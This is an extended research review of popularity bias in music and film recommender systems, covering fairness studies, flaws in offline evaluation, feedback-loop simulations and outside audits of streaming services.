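In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues examined how popularity bias affects users. Early research had mostly examined which items got too little exposure. They used about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people on the film-rating site MovieLens. They defined the 20% of films with the most ratings as popular and sorted users by the share of popular films in their profiles. Less popular films made up more than half of the profile for the bottom fifth, the niche users, while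 popular films made up over 85% on average for the top fifth.

The team trained four collaborative-filtering algorithms on 80% of the ratings, tuned them to a similar precision of about 10%, and produced ten recommendations per person. In every group, popular films made up a larger share of all four algorithms' recommendations than of the users' profiles, and the increase was largest for niche users. These users had rated the most films, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

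However, part of the difference between groups is arithmetic. Suppose an algorithm gives everyone the same ten films, each rated on average by 30% of users. The lift is 50% for someone whose own films average 20%, and 200% for someone whose films average 10%. A high lift for niche users may therefore mean only that the algorithm barely personalised its lists. That is still a failure to serve them, and a follow-up, *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), describes niche users getting "a steady diet of popular movies". Taste in genres may also play a part, as Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet found in *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) that the problem correlated with which film genres people liked.

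In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019) repeated the study with data from Last.fm, which records what its members play. They chose 1,000 users whose listening overlapped least with everyone else's, 1,000 around the median and 1,000 with the most overlap. Together these users had played 352,805 artists. The group with the least overlap had the largest prediction errors with all four personalised algorithms, but popularity lift did not differ clearly between the groups.

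*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) reviews this line of work and compares music, films and anime, with 3,000 users for each. The table gives the results for an algorithm that bases its recommendations on similar users, like the one that recommended song C to Marta.

| Data | Measure | Niche users | Middle group | Mainstream users |
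|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Average error (scale of 1 to 1,000) | 54.32 | 46.76 | 49.75 |
| Music | Popularity lift | 52% | 82% | 80% |
| Films | Average error (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Films | Popularity lift | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| Anime | Average error (scale of 1 to 10) | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Anime | Popularity lift | 74% | 22% | 8% |

Niche users have the largest errors in all three domains, and their recommendations also match their usual genres least well. But the differences in error are modest. For films, the gap between niche and mainstream users is 0.08 points on a five-point scale. In music, the middle group does better than the other two. The 2019 replication suggests this is because its members had played more artists, 715 on average compared with about 500 in the other groups. With the most accurate algorithm in that study, the niche group's error was only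 3% higher than the mainstream group's, while both were over 20% higher than the middle group's. The amount of data an algorithm has about a listener seems to matter at least as much as how unusual the listener's taste is.

The popularity lift for music shows the opposite pattern, which Kowald attributes to the measure. People usually watch a film once but play the same artist many times, and popularity lift counts each artist once. If someone has played an obscure band 500 times and ten chart acts once each, the chart acts make up most of the profile, so a list of chart acts looks like a good match. Kowald proposes weighting each artist by how often the person plays them.

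These studies provide less evidence about artists. On Last.fm, every algorithm except random selection recommended popular artists more often than obscure ones. Exposure can also be concentrated without following popularity. In the film study, one algorithm recommended only a small number of films with any frequency, although how often it recommended a film had no significant correlation with the film's number of ratings. Dinnissen and Bauer (2022), in *Fairness in Music Recommender Systems*, found that studies of popularity bias in music mostly took the user's perspective and rarely considered how the bias affects which artists appear.

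### Women and men as listeners

Lesota and colleagues tested whether popularity bias affects women and men equally, using the Last.fm histories of 4,415 women and 15,557 men. The table combines their overall results with the differences they report for each group. Popularity lift here compares the median track in a person's recommendations with the median track in their history.

| Algorithm | Lift, women | Lift, men | Accuracy (NDCG), women | Accuracy (NDCG), men |
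|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN (similar tracks) | 10% | 3% | 0.259 | 0.313 |
| SLIM (learned similarity) | 87% | 104% | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| BPR (learned lists of numbers, trained on rankings) | 4% | −6% | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| ALS (learned lists of numbers) | 344% | 310% | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| VAE (neural network) | 793% | 716% | 0.171 | 0.197 |

Four of the five algorithms pushed women further towards popular tracks than they pushed men, and all five were less accurate for women. None used gender as an input. Women made up only 22% of the users and had played 101 tracks on average, compared with 153 for men, so the algorithms had less data about each woman and fewer women to learn from. Either could explain the gap. A test with equal numbers of men and women and histories of equal length would help separate these effects from a difference in taste.

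The choice of algorithm mattered far more than gender. ItemKNN recommended music close in popularity to what people usually listened to and was still the second most accurate algorithm, so a recommender doesn't have to favour hits to predict well. These results don't cover the most obscure music, because the researchers left out tracks with fewer than five listeners.

### One algorithm, opposite conclusions

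Researchers also adapted the 2019 film study to books. In *Reproducing popularity bias in recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) traced much of the disagreement among the film, music and book studies to how each team had set up its evaluation.

A simple algorithm can produce opposite results under different settings. In *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024) took real records of who had read which books and replaced the ratings with invented ones. They ran an algorithm based on similar readers under five settings. When the ratings were random, the popularity lift was −13% if a book needed a rating from one similar reader to be eligible for recommendation, and 65% if it needed two. The stricter rule removes most obscure books because few of them have two such readers.

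In another version, everyone tended to dislike popular books. The lift was −36% when the algorithm ignored readers with opposite tastes and 187% when it included them, because it then treated their dislike of a bestseller as a reason to recommend it. The team chose extreme scenarios, but Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) added three real datasets and again found that different settings could lead to different conclusions. One of the two software packages in the 2024 study doesn't let researchers change the minimum number of similar readers. Two teams could therefore report opposite findings about an algorithm with the same name without either making a mistake.

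### Matching each person's appetite for popular items

A common remedy for popularity bias is to rank popular items lower for everyone. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, propose adjusting the recommendations to each person instead. All of them worked at Amazon Music, one as an intern.

The method works on a neural network that predicts the next item in a person's history. The researchers feed the network artificial histories containing only popular items, then others containing only obscure ones, and average its internal numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents popularity. For each user, a small additional model estimates how much more popular or obscure the recommendations are than the person's history. The method then shifts the network's internal numbers along the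 popularity direction by a matching amount, without retraining the network.

The team tested it on two sets of film ratings, one set of beer reviews and one set of check-ins at places in Tokyo. At settings that reduced accuracy by at most 10%, the mismatch between people's histories and their recommendations fell by 4% to 16%. Pushing everybody away from popular items by the same amount improved the match on only one dataset and more than doubled the mismatch on two. One reason is that the network's recommendations for films and beer were already slightly less popular than what people had chosen before. This was true even of the MovieLens data from the 2019 study, in which every personalised algorithm had recommended films that were more popular than people's past choices. The newer test used a different algorithm and lists of 100 films instead of ten, and there aren't enough famous films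 new to each person to fill a list that long.

The method left the overall popularity of recommendations roughly unchanged. It gave more obscure items to people who seek them out and fewer to people who don't, so obscure creators as a group would gain little. A service that wants to help those creators has to recommend their work more often than people's histories would suggest. Listeners may not object. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues reported in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (2024) that promoting under-represented music did not reduce listeners' satisfaction. Less familiar songs gave people a sense of discovery, which could make them more satisfied. Schirmer and colleagues did not test the method on music data, and people's appetite for hits may vary more in music, where the same person might want them at a party but not at work.

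### Language models as recommenders

Large language models can also recommend films when given a list of ones a person liked. They can pick up popularity bias from listening logs, if engineers train them on any, and from the text they learned from. They might recommend a band that critics have written about for fifty years more often than its plays warrant, and might hardly ever recommend a singer who has a large audience but little written coverage.

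*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared the share of less popular items in language models' wrong predictions with the share in their correct ones, and concluded that the models still had a popularity bias. This kind of comparison can't show whether the bias came from the text or from records of people's behaviour.

The models' training data may also include the test data. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of the MovieLens data tested, and the largest version of LLaMA 3.1 about 13%. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) reports that models which had memorised more also recommended more accurately. A high score on MovieLens may therefore reflect recall of the test data, which is weak evidence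 of how a model would handle a new listener.

Memorisation could also make popularity bias worse, because models are more likely to memorise text that recurs in their training data, and famous titles recur most. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) investigates whether this explains why many different prompts lead to the same popular articles. Fine-tuning on people's logs adds another kind of memorisation, which *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) distinguishes from what models had already learned about films. To find the source of a model's bias, auditors could compare its recommendations before and after fine-tuning, using logs that were never public.

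### The trouble with held-out data

In an offline test, the hidden plays serve as the correct answers, but people played those songs partly because a recommender, a chart or a radio station had put them forward. Said and colleagues' complaint that researchers treat behaviour "as truth" therefore applies fully here.

Suppose two songs on a hypothetical service are equally appealing, and 40% of the people who see either one play it. The service shows song H to 1,000 people and song R to 50, so the log contains 400 plays of H and 20 of R. Researchers then hide a fifth of each song's plays and count how many an algorithm finds. An algorithm that recommends H to everyone finds 80, and one that recommends R to everyone finds four. The first algorithm scores 20 times as high, although the songs differ only in how many people saw them.

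When researchers choose the hidden plays at random, popular items have an advantage that *Recommender Systems* (2023) calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because the items with the most training data are also the most common correct answers. Hiding the most recent plays instead is more realistic but doesn't solve the problem, since last month's hits are usually still popular this month. The tests also give no credit for good recommendations outside the log, a flaw that *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) also criticises. This may particularly affect listeners with niche tastes, if much of the music that would suit them has never been shown to them.

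A news experiment may illustrate the same effect. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) adjusted recommendations for readers of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet towards two target mixes of topics. Accuracy rose when the target was the mix editors had shown readers, and generally fell when the target was an equal share for every topic. Readers could click only on articles they had been offered, so their clicks were bound to favour the editors' mix to some extent, though they may also prefer it.

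To measure how misleading the usual scores are, researchers need data on what people think of items they would not otherwise have come across. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used two such datasets. In one, 51 MovieLens users stated how much they wanted to see films that several algorithms had recommended. The other recorded how 1,411 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou responded to nearly all of 3,327 short videos. They ranked about 100 versions of common algorithms by an ordinary offline test, then by these fuller responses, and compared the two rankings.

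Unrelated rankings would agree on about half of all pairs of algorithms. For lists of ten films, the best offline design agreed with the fuller responses on just under two-thirds of pairs. The algorithm that did best with the 51 users ranked 40th in that offline test. For the videos, agreement was below half with every design and sometimes as low as about 20%, so the offline tests tended to rank the worse algorithm of a pair higher.

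The video result may be extreme, because watching time is an ambiguous sign of liking and the records were not in time order. The 51 film fans judged only films that some algorithm had picked. Even so, a small gain in offline accuracy is weak evidence that people would like the recommendations better. This objection applies less to comparisons with listeners' own profiles, which don't treat the hidden plays as correct answers, although earlier recommendations shaped those profiles too.

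### Correcting for what people were shown

The usual correction is to weight each hidden play by one divided by the chance that the listener was shown the song. In the example, that chance was 10% for song H and 0.5% for song R, so a play of H counts 10 times and a play of R counts 200 times. The weighted totals are 80 × 10 = 800 for H and 4 × 200 = 800 for R, so the two songs correctly come out equal.

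The large weights make the result sensitive to a few plays. One more play of R in the hidden data would raise R's total by 25%, while one more play of H would raise H's total by about 1%. Researchers often cap the weights to limit these swings, but a cap brings back some of the bias against obscure songs.

The correction also requires knowing how likely each person was to be shown each item. A streaming service can record this, but the public Last.fm and MovieLens data contain only what people played or rated, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they use popularity as a stand-in, they will also mark down artists who are popular because people like them.

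People also don't notice every song they are offered. If only half of the people who were offered song R scrolled far enough to see it, each play should count 400 times instead of 200. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, show that when both problems are present, methods that correct for only one can remain badly biased. They propose an estimator that uses both the probability that an item is offered and the probability that it is then seen. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) similarly criticises existing corrections because some assume that the gaps in the data are random and others address one kind of bias at a time.

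Another approach is to change which items the algorithms choose from. Parajuli and colleagues gave them 1,000 films, drawn so that popular films were more likely to be included, which makes it harder to score well through popularity alone. The offline ranking then matched the users' judgements slightly better for lists of ten films but much worse for lists of 100. No design they tried worked best in every case.

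Weighting can't help with songs that nobody has played, so researchers could have a language model infer each person's preferences and judge the items missing from the log. But if the model has more information about famous items than obscure ones, it could bring popularity bias back into the test.

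## Models and simulations of popularity feedback

A test on recorded data covers a single round of recommendations, so it leaves out the feedback loop. Researchers study the loop by simulating listeners in software.

In a hypothetical case, two equally good songs have 60 and 40 plays, and the difference is pure luck. In each round, 100 people play one song each. Fifty split evenly between the songs, and the other fifty play whichever song the recommender shows them.

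Suppose two songs have 60 and 40 plays, and 100 people each play one song per round. Half choose for themselves and split evenly between the songs, and the other half play what the recommender shows them. If the recommender always shows the song with more plays, the leader gets 25 plays from the first group and 50 from the second, so after one round it has 135 of 200 plays, or 67.5%. It keeps getting 75 of every 100 new plays, so its share approaches 75%. If the recommender instead shows each song in proportion to its past plays, the leader can expect 25 + 30 = 55 new plays in the first round, which would bring its share to 57.5%. Over many rounds, its share drifts toward 50%.

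| Who follows the recommender | What it shows | Leader's share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Always the leader | 67.5% | 73.6% | 75% |
| Half | In proportion to plays | 57.5% | 53.4% | 50% |
| Everyone | Always the leader | 80% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Everyone | In proportion to plays | 60% | 60% | 60% on average |

As long as some people choose for themselves, the ranking rule determines whether a song's early lead from chance lasts. If everyone follows a proportional recommender, the song's share in any one run settles at a level that depends on chance, because a lucky early round improves its odds in all later rounds.

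Even when the artists' shares move closer together, the unlucky artist falls further behind in royalties, which depend on total plays. As the leader's share falls from 60% to 53.4%, its lead grows from 20 plays to about 74.

### When every choice comes from the list

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the feedback loop on the same million MovieLens ratings as the 2019 film study. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm, gave every user a list of films and simulated the user's choice of one, with films near the top more likely to be chosen. A formula supplied the rating, and the film was added to the user's profile if it wasn't already there. With all three algorithms they tried, the recommended films became more popular from round to round, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue.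 Both effects were strongest with BPR.

They also give a short derivation. If a log has *D* entries and users add *K* new ones that are on average *θ* more popular, the average popularity of the log rises by

*Kθ* / (*D* + *K*).

Popularity therefore keeps rising as long as *θ* is positive, and Mansoury and colleagues assume that it always is. Their assumption is plausible when people choose only from lists that favour popular items. In the two-song example with a proportional recommender and half the audience choosing evenly, new plays are less concentrated than old ones, so *θ* is negative and popularity falls.

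In the simulation, the mix of genres also changed more in women's profiles than in men's. Women were 28% of the users and had given 25% of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix in their profiles moved towards the initial mix for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the record of women's tastes changed. But a recommender can use only that record, so it would serve these women worse even if their tastes stayed the same.

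### Listeners who become more alike

An earlier paper, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), used a simulation to test whether the loop makes people behave more alike than their tastes warrant. The simulation had 100 users, each of whom would get a fixed value from each item, and ten new items arrived at every step. Users knew roughly 98% of an item's value in advance. At each step, every user multiplied that known value by 1/*n*^0.8, where *n* was the item's position, and took the item with the highest result among those they had not already taken.

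The team compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an "ideal" one that ranked items by their true value to each user. They paired each user with the person the recommender treated as most similar, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. They then subtracted the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender, since people with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things.

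When the recommenders trained only once, the extra overlap was small and soon faded. When they retrained at every step, it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in value for users. The users who did worst compared with the ideal generally had the most extra overlap. Greater homogeneity did not always mean greater concentration. Matrix factorisation, which learns lists of numbers for users and items, made users' choices about as similar as attribute-based matching did, but spread them less equally across items.

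The position weights are so steep that an item in tenth place must be worth more than six times as much as the one in first place to be chosen over it. The simulated users already know nearly everything about an item's value, so a recommender can add little to their knowledge. The simulation therefore tests the harm from bad ordering better than the benefit from discovery.

The result also depends on how the simulation pairs users. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months reproducing the simulation. They first assumed that it paired people with the most similar true tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds in their code. With those pairs, matrix factorisation and attribute matching made people less alike than the ideal recommender did, whereas with the original pairs every recommender made people more alike than the ideal one did. Chance is unlikely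 to explain the difference, because the replication averaged 400 trials for each recommender, as *T-RECS* (2021) reports, compared with ten in the original.

Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but they measure different things. Users whom a recommender treats as similar will get similar lists almost by definition, whether or not they have much in common. Pairing users by true taste comes closer to measuring what a listener might complain about, but outside a simulation nobody knows users' true tastes.

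### Diversity that rises with adoption and falls over time

Real listeners follow some recommendations and ignore others. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) models this with an adoption rate, the chance that a given choice comes from the recommender, and tests rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

The researchers used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm plays by 366 people. They trained and tested eight recommenders on six months of real records, then ran the simulation for 24 months, with each person making as many choices a day as in the real data. For each choice, the adoption rate set the probability that the person picked from a list of 20 recommendations, where items with higher scores had better odds. Otherwise, the person picked independently from a separate set of options. At the end of each month, the recommender retrained on the simulated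 choices.

The team measured individual diversity by calculating a Gini coefficient for each person across the items that person had consumed. A lower coefficient means that someone spread their consumption more evenly. At the end of the 24 months, people with higher adoption rates had lower coefficients, by a wide margin on Last.fm and a small one on Amazon, so recommendations seemed to broaden people's habits. But the coefficient also rose over the months at every adoption rate. Both results can be true because the first compares groups with one another at the end of the period, while the second tracks each group over time.

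| Adoption rate | Gini after 1 month | Gini after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

After 24 months, people who follow recommendations more often have more even habits than those who follow them less often, but both groups' habits have narrowed. Most of the same team concluded from Amazon data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) that the loop increases individual diversity, but four months later they called such increases illusory.

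That claim is too strong, because in the invented table the people with the higher adoption rate do have more even habits at every date. The narrowing is also weak evidence against recommenders, because the rates tested include zero, at which the recommender doesn't influence anyone's choices. If habits narrow even then, the rules for independent choice must cause at least some of the narrowing.

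The measure can also rate narrow listening as diverse. Someone who plays two artists equally often gets a coefficient of 0, the most diverse score possible, and so scores better than someone who explores 200 artists but has a few favourites. On Last.fm, the recommender SpectralCF made people's listening more even but barely changed the number of listeners each artist had. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that people had redistributed their plays among artists they already knew.

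Concentration across the whole catalogue depended on the data and the algorithm. On Amazon, it generally rose with adoption. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. On Last.fm, adoption changed concentration much less. The top artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them, and the similarity-based ItemKNN brought new listeners to obscure artists. In both datasets, concentration rose more and more slowly over time, so the simulations don't support the idea that a feedback loop must end with everybody playing the same few songs.

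### How independent is an independent choice?

These comparisons depend on what people do when they ignore the recommender. In the model, 40% of the options for an independent choice are the items most popular with everyone that month, 40% are the person's own past favourites and 20% are random items new to them. A formula then adjusts each option's appeal, partly according to its popularity. So even when nobody uses the recommender, the model puts popular items in front of people, much as a chart would.

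In the two-song example, suppose that 40% of the people who choose for themselves play the leader and the rest choose evenly. Without a recommender, the leader now gets 40 + 30 = 70 of every 100 new plays. If half the audience follows a recommender that always shows the leader, the leader gets 35 + 50 = 85. The recommender seems to add 15 percentage points to the leader's eventual share, compared with 25 points (from 50% to 75%) when independent listeners chose evenly.

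A popularity component in independent choice can therefore make a recommender look less harmful than it is. The component may still be realistic, since people hear hits on the radio and in shops. But the 40% share of options drawn from popular items is a fixed assumption adapted from earlier simulations, not estimated from the Last.fm listeners. The simplest check would be to repeat the runs with a share of 10% or 70% and see which findings still hold.

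### When niche listeners leave

Barlacchi and colleagues gave each person a fixed number of choices per day, so nobody in their simulation listens less because the recommendations are bad. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which people can leave, with one group that likes popular music and another that likes niche music. The service guesses each arriving listener's group and recommends music accordingly. A right guess makes members of the listener's group more likely to return, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to. The service learns from the listeners who arrive, and it adjusts much faster than they do.

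The group that turns up more often supplies more of the training data, so the service may learn to recognise that group at the other's expense. The model has a threshold for the share of listeners who like popular music:

*p** = *r*ₙ*N* / (*r*ₙ*N* + *r*ₚ*O*)

Here *r*ₙ and *r*ₚ are the rates at which niche and popular listeners return. *N* measures the strength of the signal from the niche group's typical behaviour, and *O* measures how much that behaviour resembles the popular group's. Above the threshold, the service misjudges niche listeners more than half the time, and they start to leave.

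Suppose that *N* is four times *O* and both groups return at the same rate. The threshold is 4/5, or 80%, so a service where 75% of listeners like popular music keeps its niche listeners. If popular listeners start returning twice as often as niche ones, and *N* and *O* stay the same, the threshold drops to 4/6, or 67%. The 75% share is now above the threshold, although the size of each group hasn't changed. Every niche listener who stays away lowers the threshold further. Shashidhar and colleagues prove that once a service is above the threshold, the niche group eventually disappears if the threshold never rises again.

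They also prove that the service can't lose both groups. It keeps both, whatever their sizes, if their typical behaviour stays different enough for *O* to be negative. If *O* is positive, it can still keep both under stricter conditions, when neither group is too large.

A niche group's return rate can rise at first even if the group later disappears. In one example, the two groups are equal in size and each starts with a return rate of 0.5. The threshold is 53.2%, so both groups begin to return more often, but the popular group's rate rises faster. By the time the popular group's rate is about 0.60 and the niche group's is about 0.51, the threshold has fallen to 49%. From then on, the niche group declines until it disappears. A service that checked only whether niche listening was growing would have missed the problem at first.

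The team, two of whose members work at Amazon Music, compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. They counted listeners as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mostly played niche music left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. When the team fitted the model to the logs, the service was above the threshold, and its niche listeners disappeared in the simulation.

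The difference in departures is large, but it could have other explanations. People with niche tastes may leave because the catalogue lacks the music they want, or because they also use a specialist service. The fitted model also predicts that niche listeners will disappear, which is more than the logs show. A stronger test would compare countries or periods with different shares of niche listeners and check whether departures increase at the threshold the model predicts. If the model's explanation is right, the remedy is to make the recommender equally accurate for both groups, which reduced the losses in the team's experiments.

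### Women's place in the ranking

Simulations can also compare remedies before a service tries them on users. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) first examined one round of recommendations based on Last.fm data. Women were 25.4% of the recommended solo artists, close to their 25.3% share of what people had played, so the algorithm did not add to the imbalance in shares. But the first woman on a list appeared in about eighth place on average, compared with about fourth in random lists. The first man usually appeared in first or second place. If some people mostly play women and others hardly any, the first woman will appear late in the second group's lists, which can raise the average even if the algorithm doesn't rank women lower on each list.

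The team's remedy moves every man down the ranking by a set number of places. If men move down seven places, a woman in eighth place overtakes a man in second. The team simulated 20 rounds in which listeners played all ten recommended artists and the algorithm retrained. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, and reduced accuracy by 4.9%. Moving them down 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points and reduced accuracy by 15%. Over time the algorithm itself began to recommend more women, so the remedy made less difference.

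But the simulated listeners accepted every recommendation, so they were bound to play more women once the list contained more. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) therefore tested four kinds of listener. The first played all ten artists on the list, and the second had a 50% chance of playing each one. The third also had a 50% chance of playing each artist, but had a 30% chance of stopping after each one. The fourth behaved like the third but was 10% more likely to play men. Over five rounds, the re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the kind of listener did.

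Moving men down seven places worked best. Simply moving the first woman to the top of the list increased women's overall exposure more than an established fairness algorithm, which changed the list only when women were under-represented by a statistically significant margin. Exposure was concentrated among a smaller fraction of women than of men, and only the fairness algorithm narrowed this gap.

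The team tested only a small range of user behaviour before concluding that the system matters more than its users. All four kinds of listener choose only from the list, and even the biased ones have just a mild preference. A listener who skipped every unfamiliar woman, or went back to searching for old favourites, might undo much of the effect. The team plans to test stronger biases.

### Local music

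In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied whether the feedback loop crowds out music from listeners' own countries. They used the Last.fm histories of 11,776 people, in which local music made up 18% of listening on average. In each of 100 simulated rounds, every listener added one new track from a list of ten recommendations, slightly favouring those ranked higher. The table compares the final recommendations with people's original listening.

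| Algorithm | Change in local share | Change in US share | Accuracy at the start (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | 0.03 |
| NeuMF (neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE (neural network) | −21.2% | +7.5% | 0.12 |
| BPR (learned lists of numbers) | −6.6% | +3.5% | 0.13 |
| LightGCN (neural network on a graph of users and tracks) | −3.5% | +0.5% | 0.14 |
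| ItemKNN (similar tracks) | +0.4% | +4.8% | 0.26 |

These are relative changes, so with NeuMF the local share fell from 18% to about 11%. The more accurate an algorithm was at the start, the less local music it lost. With six algorithms and one dataset this may be a coincidence, but it is plausible, because an algorithm that barely distinguishes between listeners will recommend much the same music to a Finn as to an American. The largest losses came from the algorithms that a service would have least reason to use.

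ItemKNN preserved the share of local music on average, but of the five personalised algorithms it changed individual listeners' mix of countries the most. It also came closest to matching the popularity of the music people usually listened to, so correcting for popularity wouldn't necessarily protect local music.

With NeuMF, the local share of people's listening histories fell by 66.5% in Japan, 56.6% in Italy and 35% in Finland, but by only 3.3% in the United States. The Japanese figure comes from 101 listeners. Within countries, significant falls in local music were more common than significant rises in American music, so Lesota and colleagues suspect that tracks from third countries gradually replaced much of the local music. If so, a quota that limited only American music would miss part of the problem.

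In this simulation, people never replay a track or find one for themselves. Real listeners often do both, and each habit would probably protect local music, because people would return to the local artists they already like. The label is also rough, since it records the country an artist is mainly associated with and not the language or style of the music.

### What simulations can establish

Winecoff and colleagues compare two well-known simulations from other fields. To test a proposed dam, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay in the 1950s, with pumps that reproduced water flows measured in the bay. The model indicated that the dam wouldn't improve the water supply and would do great ecological damage. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation hardly resembles a real city, but it shows that a simple preference about one's neighbours is enough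 to divide a neighbourhood. That is useful to know even though the model can't predict how divided any particular city will be.

Like Schelling's model, most simulations of recommenders can show that a mechanism is possible and refute sweeping claims. The two-song example, for instance, refutes the claim that learning from past plays always entrenches an early lead. Such simulations can also show which assumptions a result depends on, as the replication of Chaney and colleagues' study did. They can't measure how much of the concentration on a real service comes from its recommender.

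Simulations can seem to contradict each other, even on the direction of an effect, because researchers define the effect differently. Winecoff and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether recommenders narrow people's choices. Two attributed the narrowing to the feedback loop, and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. But some compared a person's choices with that person's earlier ones, while others compared the choices of different people. One of the studies did both, and found that recommendations kept individuals' choices from narrowing but made people more alike.

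A simulation of a streaming service would deserve as much trust as the model of the bay only if it replaced assumptions with measurements. It would need to include the proportion of plays that come from recommendations, what people choose without them, and how many leave when the recommendations are poor. Services can log some of this, but only experiments can show what listeners would have done otherwise. Such evidence may contradict the simulations, since Netflix's researchers found that better recommendations spread viewing across more titles. The Music Lab experiment tested popularity feedback directly by showing real listeners how often other people had downloaded each song.

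## Audits from outside the platform

In an outside audit, researchers test a live service without access to its logs or the ability to change its recommender. They have to record its recommendations as a user would see them, and the method they use determines which users their results apply to.

### Five ways to record recommendations

Sock-puppet accounts give researchers the most control, because the researchers open the accounts themselves, decide what each one plays and record what the service recommends. If two groups of accounts differ only in what they played, a consistent difference in their recommendations must come from what they played. But a few days of scripted plays provide much less history than years of listening, and a service may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

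Some services offer software developers a tool that takes a list of songs or artists and returns recommendations. Auditors can send it thousands of lists, far more than they could test with accounts. But the recommender in the app may work differently because it also has the listener's full history and perhaps their location. Companies can also withdraw these tools. In November 2024, Spotify stopped giving new applications access to a tool that recommended songs to match a chosen set.

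Scraping means using software to copy the contents of playlists, and it can cover thousands of them in many countries. It works best for playlists that are the same for everyone. When each listener gets a different version, a scraper records at most one of them. A scraped playlist also contains no information about who listened to it.

Researchers can study what real listeners hear by asking them to donate their data. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then pass on. A donated history may go back years, but it typically lists what someone played and omits the recommendations they ignored. Browser extensions capture those recommendations by recording what appears on a volunteer's screen, but they don't work in phone apps or on smart speakers, where people do much of their listening. People who volunteer for either kind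 of study may also not be typical listeners.

An invented example shows how much an audit's design can affect its result. A service in a small country has 1,000 listeners who all play the same amount of music. Nine hundred of them play no local music, and 1% of their recommendations are local. The other hundred play half local music, and 30% of their recommendations are local. Sock puppets that play only foreign hits will get 1% local music, and sock puppets modelled on the local fans will get 30%. Across all listeners, local music makes up 3.9% of recommendations and 5% of plays. Calculating the average for recommendations requires knowing how many listeners of each kind there are, which sock puppets can't show.

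### Local songs in, local songs out

The European Commission commissioned a study of how easily people come across European music and books online, and published the results on 8 April 2026. *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content* (Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues, 2026) defines discoverability as the likelihood that people will notice a work and engage with it. A consortium of six organisations worked on the study for two years, according to ECSA's *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026), slides the project manager presented to an association of composers and songwriters.

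The music magazine Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?* describes one part of the study, which tested how a recommender handles local music. The researchers gave lists of music to a popular streaming service's official recommendation tool and counted the local songs in the output. When a list contained no local artists, the local share of the output stayed close to 0% in every country they analysed. Adding local songs to the list raised this share, but by different amounts in different countries. In some smaller countries that share a language with a bigger market, the local share of the output remained well below that of the input.

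Any recommender calibrated to past listening would return no local songs to someone who had never played any, which makes the first result less damning. But the result suggests that the tool gave little or no weight to where the listener lived. A service that works the same way will seldom introduce local music to people who haven't already found it elsewhere, such as teenagers or recent immigrants.

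The shortfall in some smaller countries is stronger evidence of a problem, because there the researchers had given the tool signs of an interest in local music. A shared language may explain the shortfall. If most people who play an Austrian singer also play German ones, a system that matches similar listening patterns will find more German songs than Austrian ones to recommend alongside hers, because there are far more German artists.

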